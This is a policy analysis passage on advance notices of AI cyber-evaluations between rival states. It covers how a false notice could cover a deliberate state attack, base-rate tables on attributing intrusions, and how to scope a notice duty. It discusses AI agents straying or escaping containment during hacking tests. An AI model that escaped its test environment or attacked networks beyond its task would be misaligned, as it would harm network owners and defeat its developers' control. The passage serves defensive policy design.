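A government could announce an evaluation, attack a rival's network during the test window and blame an AI agent that had strayed from the test. That would differ from Russia's notice of its Oreshnik launch in 2024, when Russia was carrying out a real attack but correctly told Washington that the missile was not aimed at the United States.

Radar would expose a missile heading away from its announced impact area, but a notice of an AI evaluation gives no such area. A stray agent could turn up anywhere, so an attack on any network would be consistent with the notice. Identifying marks, if kept secret, can show that an intruder is probably not a criminal or a third country. But the government that sent the notice knows the marks and could give them to its own hackers, so they don't rule out a deliberate attack by that government.

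States use AI for espionage, and advance notice of a test could give them a cover story. In December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to breach several US agencies, including networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denied it. If Beijing had announced an evaluation at the time of the breach, it could have blamed a stray test, and American officials would have had good reason to doubt that explanation.

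If an intrusion happens during an announced test window, that proves little about whether it came from the test. Suppose Chinese defenders catch 100 serious intrusions a year that seem to come from the United States. Two are stray evaluations that Washington announced, and 98 are deliberate. If the deliberate attackers don't time their attacks around test windows, the number that fall inside one depends on how much of the year the windows cover.

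| Share of the year covered by test windows | Deliberate intrusions inside a window | Chance that an intrusion inside a window is a stray test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.8 | 17% |
| 25% | 24.5 | 8% |
| 50% | 49 | 4% |
| 100% | 98 | 2% |
| Any share, if attackers always wait for a window | 98 | 2% |

Even in the first row, an intrusion during a test window is much more likely to be deliberate than accidental. The notice raises the chance that the intrusion is accidental from 2% to 17%, which is enough to justify a telephone call but not to assume it was an accident. If attackers wait for test windows, the defender learns nothing from the notice about the intruder's intentions.

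Notices are more informative about intrusions outside the announced test windows than about those inside them. If Washington announces every evaluation, an intrusion outside a window can't be a test gone astray. A government that spies on its rivals might not want them to be able to rule out an accident. Also, if a developer forgot to report a test, its stray agent would look like a spy.

The entry on permission limits what an attacker could gain from a false notice. Defenders who find an intruder should remove it immediately, whether or not a test is under way. The notice should affect only whether their government makes a call before retaliating. A false notice might then delay the government's response by an hour, but it wouldn't give the attacker free access to the network during that time. The delay could matter a great deal in a war, though neither side would be likely to honour the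 notices then anyway.

### How many notices would be too many?

Developers evaluate a model repeatedly during training, so they might send far more notices than armed forces do for missile launches. Suppose five American companies each run a two-day hacking evaluation every week, on days chosen independently. They would send 260 notices a year. The chance that all five are idle at a given moment is (5 ÷ 7)^5, or about 19%, so at least one test would be under way about 81% of the time. By the reasoning in the table, an open window would be almost no evidence that an intrusion came from a test.

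Officials might also stop reading the notices. Something like this may have happened before the Norwegian launch of 1995, if Russian officials thought the letter announced another routine flight. Unread notices would matter less for AI tests, because a radar crew has to know about a launch before it appears on the screen, while a cyber-security centre can wait until a victim calls and then search its list of tests in seconds. Developers could file the notices in a standard format so that software could search them. The harm from too many notices would then come mostly from windows that cover nearly the whole year.

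A narrower duty would reduce that harm. If the five companies had to announce only 12 two-day evaluations a year between them, test windows would cover at most 24 days, or just under 7% of the year. Choosing the 12 would be difficult. A rule that covered only tests where the developer thought the model might escape would have missed evaluations like Anthropic's, because a developer that sets up a test wrongly usually believes it is contained. The duty should depend on what the model could do if it got out and how many agents are running, rather than on the developer's confidence in its containment.
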